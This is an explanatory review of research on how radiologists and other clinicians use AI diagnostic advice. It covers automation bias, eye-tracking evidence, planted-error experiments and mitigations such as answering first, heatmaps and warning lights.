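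The researchers' checks show that the choice of experts matters. A negative number in the table means the history or the machine brought radiologists closer to the standard. The standard errors are all about 0.004, so effects smaller than about 0.008 could easily be due to chance.

| Standard | Effect of history | Effect of machine | Radiologists less accurate than the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
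| Five specialists | −0.009 | +0.003 | 78% |
| Five specialists, clear cases only | −0.004 | +0.007 | 61% |
| Other participants who saw the history | −0.014 | +0.008 | 43% |
| Other participants who saw only the X-ray | +0.003 | +0.019 | 48% |

The patient's history clearly helps radiologists only when the specialists who set the reference standard had also read it. This could be because the history helps readers reach the correct diagnosis, or because it leads them all to the same answer. For example, if a doctor's note mentions suspected pneumonia, both the specialists and the radiologists may become more likely to see pneumonia, whether or not the patient has it.

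*CheXthought* (2026), a collection of radiologists' and trainees' written reasoning about chest X-rays, gives some grounds for this concern. Readings that mentioned the clinical context were right 29.4% of the time, compared with 24.9% for those that did not. The benefit was largest for conditions that the doctor's request often names or strongly implies. Context can therefore improve a reading partly by supplying the suspected answer, which helps the patient only if the suspicion is correct.

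The claim that the machine outperformed most radiologists also depends on the standard. A standard based on the participants' own readings favours them, because they may share mistakes that the machine does not make, so 43% is probably too low. But giving radiologists the machine's output had no substantial average benefit under any of the alternative standards, so this result is more robust than the benefit of the history.

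### Giving each case to a person or a machine

Agarwal and colleagues used their results to work out whether each case should go to the machine alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the machine's output. They assumed that a radiologist's reading costs $10 and the machine's costs nothing, and varied the assumed cost of a missed finding. For opacities, the machine should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is very costly, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, and in most of these they should not see the machine's output.

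Radiologists using the machine's output are rarely the best choice to decide a case. When the machine is confident that a finding is absent, its output improves radiologists' answers, but the machine alone does better still. When the machine is uncertain, radiologists do better without its output. The best policy would be very different if radiologists combined the evidence perfectly. With a miss costing $10,000, radiologists using the machine's output would then decide 79% of cases, and the machine would decide the rest only because the radiologist would have reached the same decision.

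The calculation covers one finding at a time, which limits how far a hospital could apply it. If the machine rules out an opacity, someone may still have to check the same X-ray for a broken rib, so the hospital would save less of the radiologist's time than the calculation implies. Radiologists might also read cases differently if they knew they received only those that were difficult for the machine.

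*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) uses the same data to choose between the same three options but leaves out all the readings made with clinical history, because reading the history could add to the cost. A policy based only on the remaining readings cannot account for what radiologists learn from the history.

Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the original study, has also argued for separate roles for AI and humans in practice. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* reports that Rajpurkar and colleagues want a clinical certification for AI systems in addition to the FDA's safety oversight, because certifying a system for clinical use requires understanding how it fits into daily work.

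### What training might change

Agarwal and colleagues present their policy as the best one unless radiologists' mistakes can be corrected. The possible gain from correcting them is moderate. One measure of accuracy is the chance that a reader gives a higher probability of a finding to a patient who has it than to one who does not. The machine alone scored 0.85 on this measure, and a statistical formula that combined its output with the radiologists' estimates scored 0.88.

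In their earlier training, the radiologists read about the machine's accuracy, studied 50 X-rays with its output and had to pass a comprehension test. They learned that the machine used only the image, but they also needed to know how much its evidence overlapped with their own.

Training that only encouraged radiologists to trust the machine could make double counting worse. In the faint haze example, a radiologist who gave full weight to both kinds of evidence would move from 30% to 51% instead of 37%. Better training might show radiologists pairs of cases in which the machine gives the same probability, in one case because of a shadow they have already noticed and in the other because of one they have missed.

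Neither experience nor accuracy without the machine reliably predicted which radiologists benefited from it. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found larger gains among radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy. Feedback on their past readings is therefore a plausible form of training, but the finding is a correlation, and these radiologists may differ from the others in ways that feedback would not change.

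A hospital could also have software combine the radiologist's judgement with the machine's. The radiologist would read the X-ray and the history and enter a probability without seeing the machine's output. A formula would then combine the two, allowing for the fact that both rely on the same X-ray. This would prevent the machine's output from leading the radiologist to double count the image or neglect the history. But radiologists who knew about the formula might exaggerate their estimates to get the result they wanted. Agarwal and colleagues leave this possibility for future research.

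## Eye-tracking studies of where clinicians look

RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) describes a common eye-tracking set-up, in which two infrared lights illuminate the reader's eyes and a camera records the reflections. Software then works out where on the screen the reader is looking. For tasks away from a screen, clinicians wear glasses with one camera facing the room and two facing their eyes.

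The tracker records where each fixation falls, how long it lasts, and the quick jumps between fixations. It does not record how much the person took in at each point, so researchers have to infer that.

### From gaze to attention

People can notice things they are not looking at. *What do experts look at and what do experts find* (Wolfe, Wu and colleagues, 2021) suggests staring at a line of text while wiggling a finger at arm's length to one side. The reader can follow the finger without looking away from the text.

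People can also look at something and fail to notice it. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules, which are small, round spots that may be cancer. The researchers had added a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule to the last scan, and 83% of the radiologists did not notice it. Most of those who missed it had looked directly at it, according to Brigham and Women's Hospital.

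Radiologists can look straight at an abnormality and miss it, even when they are searching for it. Researchers sort these misses by how long the reader's eyes rested on the abnormality. Wolfe and colleagues did this with 17 readers, most of them radiologists or trainees, who searched 80 mammograms for masses. The table covers cases in which the reader missed a mass without marking a wrong spot instead.

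| Type of miss | What the eyes did | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|
| Search error | Never landed on or near the mass | 25% |
| Recognition error | Rested on it for less than about half a second | 25% |
| Decision error | Rested on it for longer | 50% |

An earlier study of chest X-rays, *Detection or decision errors?* (2004), also found that readers had fixated on most of the nodules they missed, and concluded that most errors were decision errors.

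Eye-tracking studies often report coverage, the share of an image that a reader looked at. Researchers draw a circle around each fixation and count everything inside it as covered. This is a rough measure of what the reader saw. In the mammogram study, readers whose eyes were two degrees from a mass (roughly a thumb's width at arm's length) looked at it next only about 30% of the time. When readers missed a mass and marked nothing else, they had covered about as much of the image as when there was no mass, so they had not simply stopped too soon.

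### When the machine is mostly right

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, July 2025) compared how 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women with and without a commercial AI system. Half of the women had breast cancer. The system scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100.

| Average | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
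| Overall accuracy (area under the curve) | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Reading time | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds |
| Share of the breast covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time spent fixating on the lesion | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| Time until first fixation on the lesion | 3.4 seconds | 3.8 seconds |

Chance would not easily explain the changes in coverage, time spent looking at the lesion or area under the curve (the probability that a radiologist rates a woman with cancer as more suspicious than one without). The other differences could be due to chance.

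With AI, the radiologists covered about a seventh less of the breast and looked at the lesions for almost a quarter longer, in about the same total time. Gommers told RSNA that low scores probably reassured radiologists and helped them get through clearly normal cases faster, while high scores prompted a second, more careful look. The radiologists switched on the region markers themselves, and covered more of the breast before doing so than afterwards.

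Concentrating on marked regions helps if the cancer is in one of them. This system did better alone than the radiologists did with its help, as Wolfe noted in an editorial quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. The averages therefore mostly show where radiologists look when the machine is right.

They also come from a set in which half the women had cancer. In North American screening, the figure is about 0.4%, according to Wolfe's editorial in Diagnostic Imaging (2025). People tend to stop searching sooner when most images are normal, so the radiologists may have searched these images more thoroughly than they would in daily work.

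AI does not always narrow the search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes around suspected nodules. On X-rays where the box was in the right place, their eyes reached the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner with the box, but they took 4.9 seconds longer overall and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. However, they always read the X-rays with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later, so practice or familiarity could explain some of the drop in time and coverage at the second reading.

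### Missed cancers and false alarms

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, used cases on which the machine was often wrong. Ten readers from Britain's NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read mammograms from 60 women, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial system that marked every region it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The system had missed the cancer in 14 cases, raised a false alarm in another 14, marked the cancer in 26, and left 6 healthy cases unmarked.

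The readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed a cancer, but their median specificity rose from 21% to 39% when it raised a false alarm.

One explanation is that readers can check a marked spot and reject it, but when nothing is marked they are reassured and have no particular spot to check. This fits the missed cancers well. But being able to check a mark would explain only why a false alarm did no harm, not why readers did better with a false alarm than with no AI at all.

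The results look less asymmetric if both are expressed as the share of women whom readers recalled, or called back for further tests.

| AI output | Recalled without AI | Recalled with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 71% | 39% |
| Raised a false alarm | 79% | 61% |

Readers recalled fewer of the women with cancer, which harmed them, and fewer of the healthy women, which spared some of them unnecessary tests. A general reluctance to recall at the second reading could have produced both changes, whatever the AI displayed. A control group that read the mammograms twice without AI would show how much of the fall was unrelated to the AI.

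The AI's marks may also have reassured readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows the scan of a healthy woman on which the AI marked three regions, two scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something for recall without AI, but only two did with it. The study counts the AI's marks as a false alarm, but a reader could reasonably take a score of 35% to mean the region was probably harmless. Readers may also have dropped suspicions about other parts of the breast because the AI had left them unmarked.

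Readers do not always reject a machine's visible mistakes. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, takes the results as a sign that radiologists handle false alarms well, but the radiologists still recalled 61% of the healthy women in that group. In Matsumoto and colleagues' study, one of the three radiologists cleared 58% of 12 healthy X-rays without boxes but only 17% when a box marked a harmless structure. The inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' planted-error study also often followed suggestions that were too high.

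In ordinary screening, clinicians can be right to find an unmarked scan reassuring. Suppose 40 of 10,000 women have cancer, and the software marks 36 of them and half of the healthy women. Of the 4,984 women with unmarked scans, 4 have cancer, or about 1 in 1,250. In Taib and colleagues' set, two-thirds of the women had cancer and the software missed 35% of those cancers, so the same reassurance could lead clinicians to miss many cancers. Hospital records are needed to show whether the same asymmetry appears at normal rates of disease.

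### Whether gaze explains the missed cancers

When the AI missed a cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations a second, compared with 0.47 without AI. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Pesapane writes that the eye-tracking data "explained the mechanism" behind the fall in sensitivity. But the fixation rate fell by only 6%, while readers missed far more cancers.

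A simple model shows how large this mismatch is. Suppose every fixation has the same independent chance, q, of revealing the cancer. After n fixations,

chance of finding the cancer = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

At these two rates, a reader would make about 12 fixations in 25 seconds without AI and 11 with it. If readers find 71% of cancers with 12 fixations, q is about 0.1, and they would find about 68% with 11. Sensitivity would fall to about 39% only if they made 5 fixations.

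Some fixations are more useful than others, and a reader might leave out the one that would have landed on the cancer. The overall rate cannot rule this out. Sorting the missed cancers into search, recognition and decision errors would help, because a rise in search errors would mean that readers had stopped looking in the right place. In Gommers and colleagues' study, AI made no clear difference to the rates of the three types.

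Readers may instead have looked at the cancer and judged it differently. A radiologist who would have recalled a woman with a faint shadow as a precaution might decide not to when the software has not marked it. The radiologist's eyes could follow the same path with or without the software. Half of the misses in Wolfe and colleagues' study came after a long look at the mass, so this explanation is at least as plausible as a failure to search.

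Another reason for doubt is that small reductions in looking accompanied both a loss and a gain in accuracy. When the AI raised a false alarm, readers' average fixation fell from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, which Hall quotes the researchers as calling a quicker, more superficial review, but the readers' specificity improved. Pesapane and AuntMinnie report the shorter fixations for the missed cancers, while Taib and colleagues' own abstract reports them for the false alarms.

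Readers in Taib and colleagues' study always saw the images with AI second, so they could have searched less because the images were familiar. Matsumoto and colleagues used the opposite order and found less searching without AI, so readers in both studies searched less at the second reading. However, familiarity alone should also have affected the cases in which the AI was right, and Taib and colleagues found no change in fixations there. This suggests that the wrong output had an effect, though the evidence is weak because there were ten readers and the differences were small. Having half the readers start with AI would have separated its effect from the effect of rereading the images.

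### Novices and experts

In *The Impact of AI on Eye Gaze Patterns in Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, Belde, Kapaj and colleagues studied the order in which radiologists look at the parts of an image. Six trainees and six expert chest radiologists read 50 chest X-rays before, during and after the use of AI.

The researchers divided each X-ray into a grid of 49 squares and recorded the order in which each reader looked at them. They compared sequences using the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. For example, a reader might look at squares B2, C2, C3 and D3 on one X-ray, and B2, C3, D3 and D4 on the next. Deleting C2 and adding D4 turns the first sequence into the second, so the distance is 2. Dividing by the length of the sequence gives 0.5, on a scale from 0 for identical sequences to 1 for completely different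 ones. A reader who searches every X-ray in the same order gets low values.

The trainees' search became much less systematic with AI and stayed less systematic after the researchers removed it. The experts' search did not change significantly. Belde and colleagues conclude that AI may interfere with the search habits that trainees are still forming.

A less systematic search is not necessarily worse. AI marks appear in different places on different X-rays, so a reader who checks them will follow a different path each time. This cannot explain why the change lasted once the marks were gone. Tiredness or boredom might, since every reader went through the three stages in the same order. A comparison group that read three times without AI would show whether trainees' search becomes less orderly anyway.

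The machine can influence experts even when their gaze stays steady. In Taib and colleagues' study, highly experienced readers' fixations changed only slightly when the AI missed a cancer, but their recall decisions changed a great deal.

### Unsafe advice in intensive care

An experiment at Imperial College London tested whether doctors go back to the patient when a machine's advice looks dangerous. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) and *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) both report on it. In a mock intensive care room, 38 doctors treated six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The room had a mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse.

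The doctors examined each patient and chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed them what they believed was an AI's recommendation, with four kinds of explanation. They could then change their doses. The researchers had written all the recommendations. Four were safe, and two were unsafe because the doses were far too high or too low.

The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% if it includes cases in which the doctor asked for a senior opinion.

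The eye tracker produced usable data for 19 of the doctors. They made an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe, an increase of 37%. Nearly all the extra fixations were on the recommendation. Fixations on the explanations showed no clear increase, though the study was too small to rule one out. The doctors did not look more at the monitor or the chart after unsafe advice than after safe advice, so they apparently rejected the unsafe advice without going back to the patient's data.

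The clinicians may not have needed to recheck the chart, because they had examined the patient minutes earlier and already chosen a dose, so they could compare the machine's dose with what they remembered. The unsafe doses were also extreme. With a subtler mistake, such as a dose that was wrong only because of one blood result, they might have gone back to the chart, or they might have missed the error.

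The number of fixations did not predict how far a doctor moved towards the AI's dose. Doctors' ratings of how useful each explanation was did not match how much they had looked at it either.

The explanations in this experiment described the AI's reasoning, for example by listing the inputs that had influenced it most, and they were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe. Explanations that direct the reader back to the evidence may have a different effect. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), 56 medical students and doctors looked for fluid around the lungs on 24 chest X-rays. The AI's answer was wrong on six. Half the participants could open a card with instructions on which part of the X-ray to check and what to look for there.

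When the AI was wrong, participants who had access to the card switched their gaze between the AI's answer and the X-ray more often, and looked at the X-ray for longer, than those without the card. Gaze switching measures reconsidering more directly than a total count of fixations does, because it shows that readers returned to the X-ray after seeing the AI's answer. However, the card carried an instruction to look at the X-ray, so participants may have looked more partly because they were following it.

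### What gaze can show about thought

Eye tracking can provide strong evidence that a clinician deferred if the clinician had not already seen the patient's data. A doctor who accepts the machine's diagnosis without ever looking at the X-ray cannot have checked it against the image. Not looking again is much weaker evidence in a clinician-first study, such as the intensive care experiment, because clinicians examine the case before they see the machine's judgement.

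A longer look is harder to interpret, because radiologists can look longer at a nodule and still miss it. DiGirolamo, Sorcini and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Conscious Detection of "Missed" Lung Nodules by Radiologists*, recorded the gaze and pupil size of six radiologists as they searched 18 chest scans containing 16 nodules in total. The radiologists missed 59% of the nodules on average. But their eyes rested on the missed nodules for 228 milliseconds, compared with 175 milliseconds on similar areas of normal tissue, and their pupils were larger when they looked at the missed nodules. Six people without medical training showed no clear difference.

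DiGirolamo and colleagues conclude that the radiologists detected the nodules without being aware of them. The radiologists might instead have briefly noticed something and dismissed it, which would also leave the nodule unreported. An eye tracker would record the same longer fixation in either case.

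## Experiments on when and how the advice is shown

If a machine's marks change where clinicians look and which patients they recall, an obvious precaution is to have clinicians finish their own reading before they see the marks. Pesapane gives radiology residents this advice and calls it the easiest available protection against anchoring on someone else's answer.

Nguyen, in *Don't let AI steal your first thought*, argues for the same rule as a way to protect training. A doctor seeing a patient with chest pain has to consider several explanations. In a US study of 42.6 million emergency visits for chest pain, only 5.1% of patients had acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Trainees who always start from a machine's list of explanations get no practice making their own, and may never learn to notice what a list leaves out. Nguyen calls this "never-skilling". It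 would take years to appear, so the experiments below test only whether answering first protects the current patient.

Some evidence also counts against the rule. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites research in which suggestions clearly improved physicians' accuracy when given before the physicians had formed a hypothesis, but barely helped afterwards. Clinicians who have settled on an answer may resist good advice as well as bad.

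A remedy improves discrimination if clinicians reject more of the wrong advice without also rejecting more of the right advice. If they reject more of both, they are only relying on the machine less.

### Reading before or after the machine

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment led by Pesapane at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: first alone, then with an AI's recommended category on a scale like BI-RADS, and finally with the category and a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the AI. The researchers shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category without telling the radiologists. Some of the altered recommendations appeared before the radiologist's own reading and others after it.

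| What the AI showed | Machine-first: followed the wrong advice | Clinician-first: gave up a correct answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Category only | 36.1% (65 of 180) | 33.9% (61 of 180) |
| Category and heatmap | 17.8% (32 of 180) | 17.2% (31 of 180) |

The order made little difference, though the study was too small to rule out a moderate one. Even if every reading were independent, the true gap with the category alone could be anywhere from 12 points in favour of reading first to 8 points against it.

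The two columns also measure different things, because the machine-first figure includes mistakes that the radiologists would have made without advice, while the clinician-first figure includes only changes from right to wrong. Those changes were possible only when the first answer was right. Working alone, the radiologists were right on 86.2% of the mammograms whose recommendations the researchers left unaltered. If they did equally well on the others, they had about 155 correct first answers and abandoned 39% of them, so answering first gave them no visible protection.

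Veterinary radiologists held on to their first answers much more firmly. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 of them to look for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output along with the image, and eight saw it only after recording their own answers. A red triangle marked every finding with an AI confidence of at least 60%.

The eight veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed 5% of their answers. The radiologists in Milan may have changed their assessments more readily partly because moving a mammogram by one category is a small step that doesn't require admitting they overlooked something. A veterinary radiologist who changed an answer had to call a finding present after calling it absent, or the reverse.

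The red triangles did influence the radiologists who saw them from the start. Findings with a confidence just above 60% had a triangle and those just below did not, but the two sets should otherwise differ little. The machine-first group reported 48% of the findings just above this threshold and 20% of those just below, a difference of 28 points. In the clinician-first group, the difference was 15 points. That group rarely changed an answer after seeing the triangles, so most of its difference must come from the findings themselves. Subtracting 15 from 28 leaves roughly 13 points as the effect of seeing the triangles early.

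Showing the AI's advice early raised agreement with it, whether the advice was right or wrong. The table shows accuracy on the findings that radiologists are least likely to dispute.

| Group | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-first | 96% | 62% |
| Clinician-first | 94% | 66% |

Answering first seems to have made the radiologists rely less on the AI but not made them better at telling when it was right. It lowered their accuracy by 2 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 4 when the AI was wrong. On these figures, answering first would raise overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong on more than a third of findings, and it was wrong on 6%. The differences are small and uncertain, and overall accuracy was 91% in the machine-first group and 90% in the clinician-first group.

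The machine-first group did not always defer to the AI. When its members reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, they said they would ask a colleague for a second opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% in the other group. For findings that needed immediate care, the figures were 22% and 9%. These estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that some radiologists took a disagreement more seriously when they saw it while still working on the image. Those who answered first had already finished when they saw the AI's output, and often spent little time on it. Both groups took about 190 seconds per image on average.

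Asking clinicians for a first answer is useful even if it does not protect the patient, because a hospital can then count how often its own clinicians switch in each direction. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision for this purpose.

### When physicians do change their minds

Clinicians sometimes readily revise their first answer after consulting a machine. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 US physicians a heart tracing and a video of an actor playing a patient with a possible heart problem. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions on urgency, risk and treatment. After each answer they consulted GPT-4, through prepared text for two questions and by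 chat for the other two, and could then change their answer. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white male patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female patient.

The researchers randomised only which patient the physicians saw. No group answered twice without GPT-4, so answering a second time may itself account for part of the gain. The physicians also knew the study was about AI's influence on decisions, and a researcher watched them as they answered.

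Physicians improved most on the first question. Only 12% initially gave the right answer, aspirin and immediate referral to the emergency department, while 62% chose a stress test within two or three days. When Goh and colleagues gave the same case to the May 2024 version of ChatGPT, it sometimes recommended the stress test too. That advice would have confirmed the mistake most physicians had made, and answering first would not have helped them.

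The trial included no planted errors, so it shows that physicians will accept good advice after committing to an answer, but not whether they would resist bad advice. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* has the same limitation, because every AI output in the study was correct. Emergency physicians read chest X-rays for collapsed lungs and then saw an AI's alert. They then ordered CT scans for about two-thirds of the subtle cases they had first missed.

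The physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial had one patient and four questions to consider, and the machine gave reasons for its advice. The veterinary radiologists had 33 findings to recheck on every image, and saw only a confidence score and sometimes a triangle. The effort of reopening a case could explain much of the difference in how often the two groups revised their judgements.

A rule that clinicians must answer before seeing the advice is also easier to apply when they are reading an image than when they are talking to a patient. In Cusacovich and colleagues' copilot study, suggestions appeared while the doctors were still questioning the patient. A doctor at that stage has several partial ideas, and it is not obvious when they should count as a first answer.

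### Heatmaps

In the Milan experiment, heatmaps cut the rate of biased decisions by about half in both orders of presentation. Adding a heatmap appears to have helped more than changing when the AI's category appeared.

Whether this would work on an AI's real errors depends on how the researchers made the maps. They used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to a network's output. Suppose the AI rated a mammogram as probably harmless and the researchers raised the rating to suspicious. A map made for the original rating might highlight nothing suspicious, and the mismatch would reveal the planted error. Radiologists would not get this clue from an AI's own error, because the rating and the map come from the same calculation. AuntMinnieEurope's article describes the maps as showing the model's areas of attention, but does not say whether they were made for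 the original or the altered recommendations.

The radiologists also always saw the heatmaps last, on their third reading of the same mammograms. By then they may have known the images better or become more suspicious of the AI. A group that read twice with the category alone would show how much of the improvement came from repetition. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The raw counts imply that heatmaps lowered the odds of following wrong advice in the machine-first readings by 62%, but the researchers' adjusted estimate is 44% (95% confidence interval 29% to 56%).

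Some evidence suggests that the radiologists did not just become more dismissive of the AI. When its advice was unaltered, they were right 90.1% of the time with the category and heatmap, compared with 86.2% when reading alone, so they still benefited from good advice. To show that they got better at telling good advice from bad, the researchers would also need to compare the 90.1% with accuracy on the same mammograms when the AI showed only its category. If that accuracy were 92%, for example, the heatmaps would have led radiologists to reject some good advice along with the bad.

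The two least experienced radiologists improved most. The share of wrong machine-first advice they followed fell from 41.7% to 20.0%. The two most experienced started at 30.0% and, with heatmaps, still made a biased decision in about one in six altered cases. With two people at each level, personal habits could explain these differences.

Other evidence on explanations is less encouraging. In Jabbour's 2023 experiment, highlighting irrelevant parts of an X-ray did little to stop clinicians following a biased model. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* mentions earlier research in which explanations increased reliance on AI advice even when the advice was wrong. Pesapane warns residents that a heatmap shows where the AI found something but not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing. He recommends treating the heatmap as a prompt to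 look again.

### Warning lights

A warning can instead indicate how far clinicians should trust each piece of advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi's group gave 72 physicians with AI training six vignettes and access to ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, beside each recommendation, a numeric accuracy rating with a traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

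Flawed advice lowered scores by 14.0 points in the group's 2025 trial, so the cues may have recovered about half of such a loss. But the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT, and the confidence interval for the cues' effect includes both a trivial benefit and a nearly complete recovery.

The traffic light probably contributed more to the result than the accuracy figure. The figure described ChatGPT's normal performance, but half the recommendations in the trial were wrong, so the figure alone could have encouraged physicians to trust them too much. A third group that saw only the figure would separate the two effects.

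The higher scores don't show whether the light made physicians reconsider the case. When the light was red, a physician could have gone back to the vignette, or simply dropped ChatGPT's recommendation because the three rating models had rated it poorly. In the second case, the physician would have deferred to the rating models instead of ChatGPT.

A control arm with shuffled lights would help to tell these apart. Its physicians would see as many red and green lights as the treatment group, but the colours would be unrelated to accuracy.

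| Recommendation | Light | If red prompts a second look | If physicians obey the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Red | Often reject it | Reject it |
| Right | Red | Usually keep it after checking | Reject it |
| Wrong | Green | May accept it unchecked | Accept it |

The most informative cases would be correct recommendations shown with a red light, because a physician who follows the light will reject a correct answer, while one who takes the time to check the vignette will usually find that the advice fits and keep it.

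Obeying the light can still be good for patients if the light is accurate, but the trial may overstate how accurate it would be in practice. The researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's advice, so the other models were unlikely to make the same ones. When ChatGPT makes a mistake by itself, the same case may mislead the other models too, and the light could then be green.

The published result combines sound and flawed recommendations in one score, so it cannot show how the cues affected each. If the whole gain came from the three flawed vignettes, physicians scored about 15 points higher on those and no lower on the rest, which would mean that the physician and the light together were better at telling sound advice from flawed. But a larger gain on the flawed vignettes and a loss on the sound ones could produce the same average.

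Developers are building similar warnings into image-reading software. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram* (Hall, 2026) reports on a mammography system, presented at the RSNA radiology conference, that indicates how reliable its own reading is. The system had a sensitivity of 93%, and 94.6% of the women it cleared did not have cancer. In ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, a system with that sensitivity should be right about well over 99% of the women it clears, so the test set must have contained far more cancers than usual. These figures measure only the software's accuracy, and a reader study is needed to test whether radiologists would respond to its warnings by looking again.

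### Hiding unreliable advice

Software can also withhold advice that is likely to be wrong. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment on acute respiratory failure, it did this for some clinicians, while the others who worked with the AI saw the advice. The comparison rests on 28 predictions on which the model was right only 10% of the time.

| What clinicians saw | Correct diagnoses | Missed diagnoses (of patients with the condition) | False positives (of patients without it) |
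|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 39% | 27% |
| The mostly wrong predictions | 56% | 44% | 43% |
| A message that the model deferred | 64% | 46% | 21% |

Hiding the wrong predictions halved false positives compared with showing them, but did not reduce missed diagnoses. If half the patients have the condition and a missed diagnosis is twice as harmful as a false positive, the total harm per 100 judgements would be 52.5 units without AI, 65.5 with the wrong predictions shown and 56.5 with the message shown instead. Hiding bad advice would therefore be better than showing it but slightly worse than having no AI.

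Clinicians missed more diagnoses and treatments than they did with no AI, but only the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. They had to pass a check on what the message meant, so misreading a hidden prediction may not fully explain these misses. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the conditions with visible predictions came to mind more easily. A patient could have more than one of the three conditions, so a high score for pneumonia might draw attention away from heart failure if the heart failure score was hidden.

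Wrong predictions lowered the accuracy of nurse practitioners and physician assistants by 21 points, and hiding those predictions restored 15 of the lost points. Physicians lost 6 points and regained 4, but the study was too small to test the difference between the groups.

Selective display does not make clinicians better at judging advice, because the software filters the advice before they see it. Jabbour and colleagues already knew the diagnoses, so they could choose which predictions to hide, and they also hid a few harmless ones to imitate an imperfect system. A hospital's software would have to estimate the reliability of its own predictions. It would still show wrong predictions that it had rated as reliable, and clinicians used to seeing only reliable advice might be especially likely to follow them.

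### Forcing clinicians to reflect

Psychologists use the term cognitive forcing for any step that makes people slow down and think before they decide. *To trust or to think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested such steps on lay people receiving AI advice. According to Fogliato and colleagues' summary, people who had to answer before seeing the AI's output followed its wrong advice less often. Other versions show advice only on request or make people wait while the AI appears to load. These steps improved performance and reduced reliance on the AI, but they took more time, and people trusted the AI less and were less willing to work with it.

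Results with lay people are mixed. Fogliato and colleagues cite two other experiments, one of which found that answering before seeing the advice improved predictions only marginally, while the other found no effect on accuracy. The Milan and veterinary studies tested the same step with professionals, and neither found better discrimination.

Making clinicians think for longer may not be enough. Jabbour and colleagues cite research suggesting that clinicians make more diagnostic errors when they reason slowly and analytically than when they reason quickly. Slowness need not cause these errors, since people also slow down on hard cases. But extra time helps little if a clinician lacks the knowledge to spot a mistake or has no new evidence to examine. In Han and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment, by contrast, the card specified which part of the X-ray to check.

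Fogliato and colleagues propose a narrower requirement, which would apply only when a radiologist disagrees with a confident AI about a finding that needs immediate care. The radiologist would then have to write down their reasons or get a second radiologist's opinion. This would direct effort to the cases where a mistake matters most, but it would also make overruling the AI more work than following it, and a hurried radiologist could agree just to avoid the extra step. Software that asked for the supporting evidence on the image whichever answer the radiologist chose would remove that incentive, but it would take time in the many cases where the radiologist and the AI were both right.

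## The machine as a worthy opponent

The machine is still an adviser when clinicians answer before seeing its judgement, or when it shows them heatmaps or warning lights. Another proposal is to make it an opponent. Chess players check their moves more carefully against a strong rival than against a beginner. On this view, experts likewise think harder when a capable machine argues against their diagnosis than when a machine gives them one.

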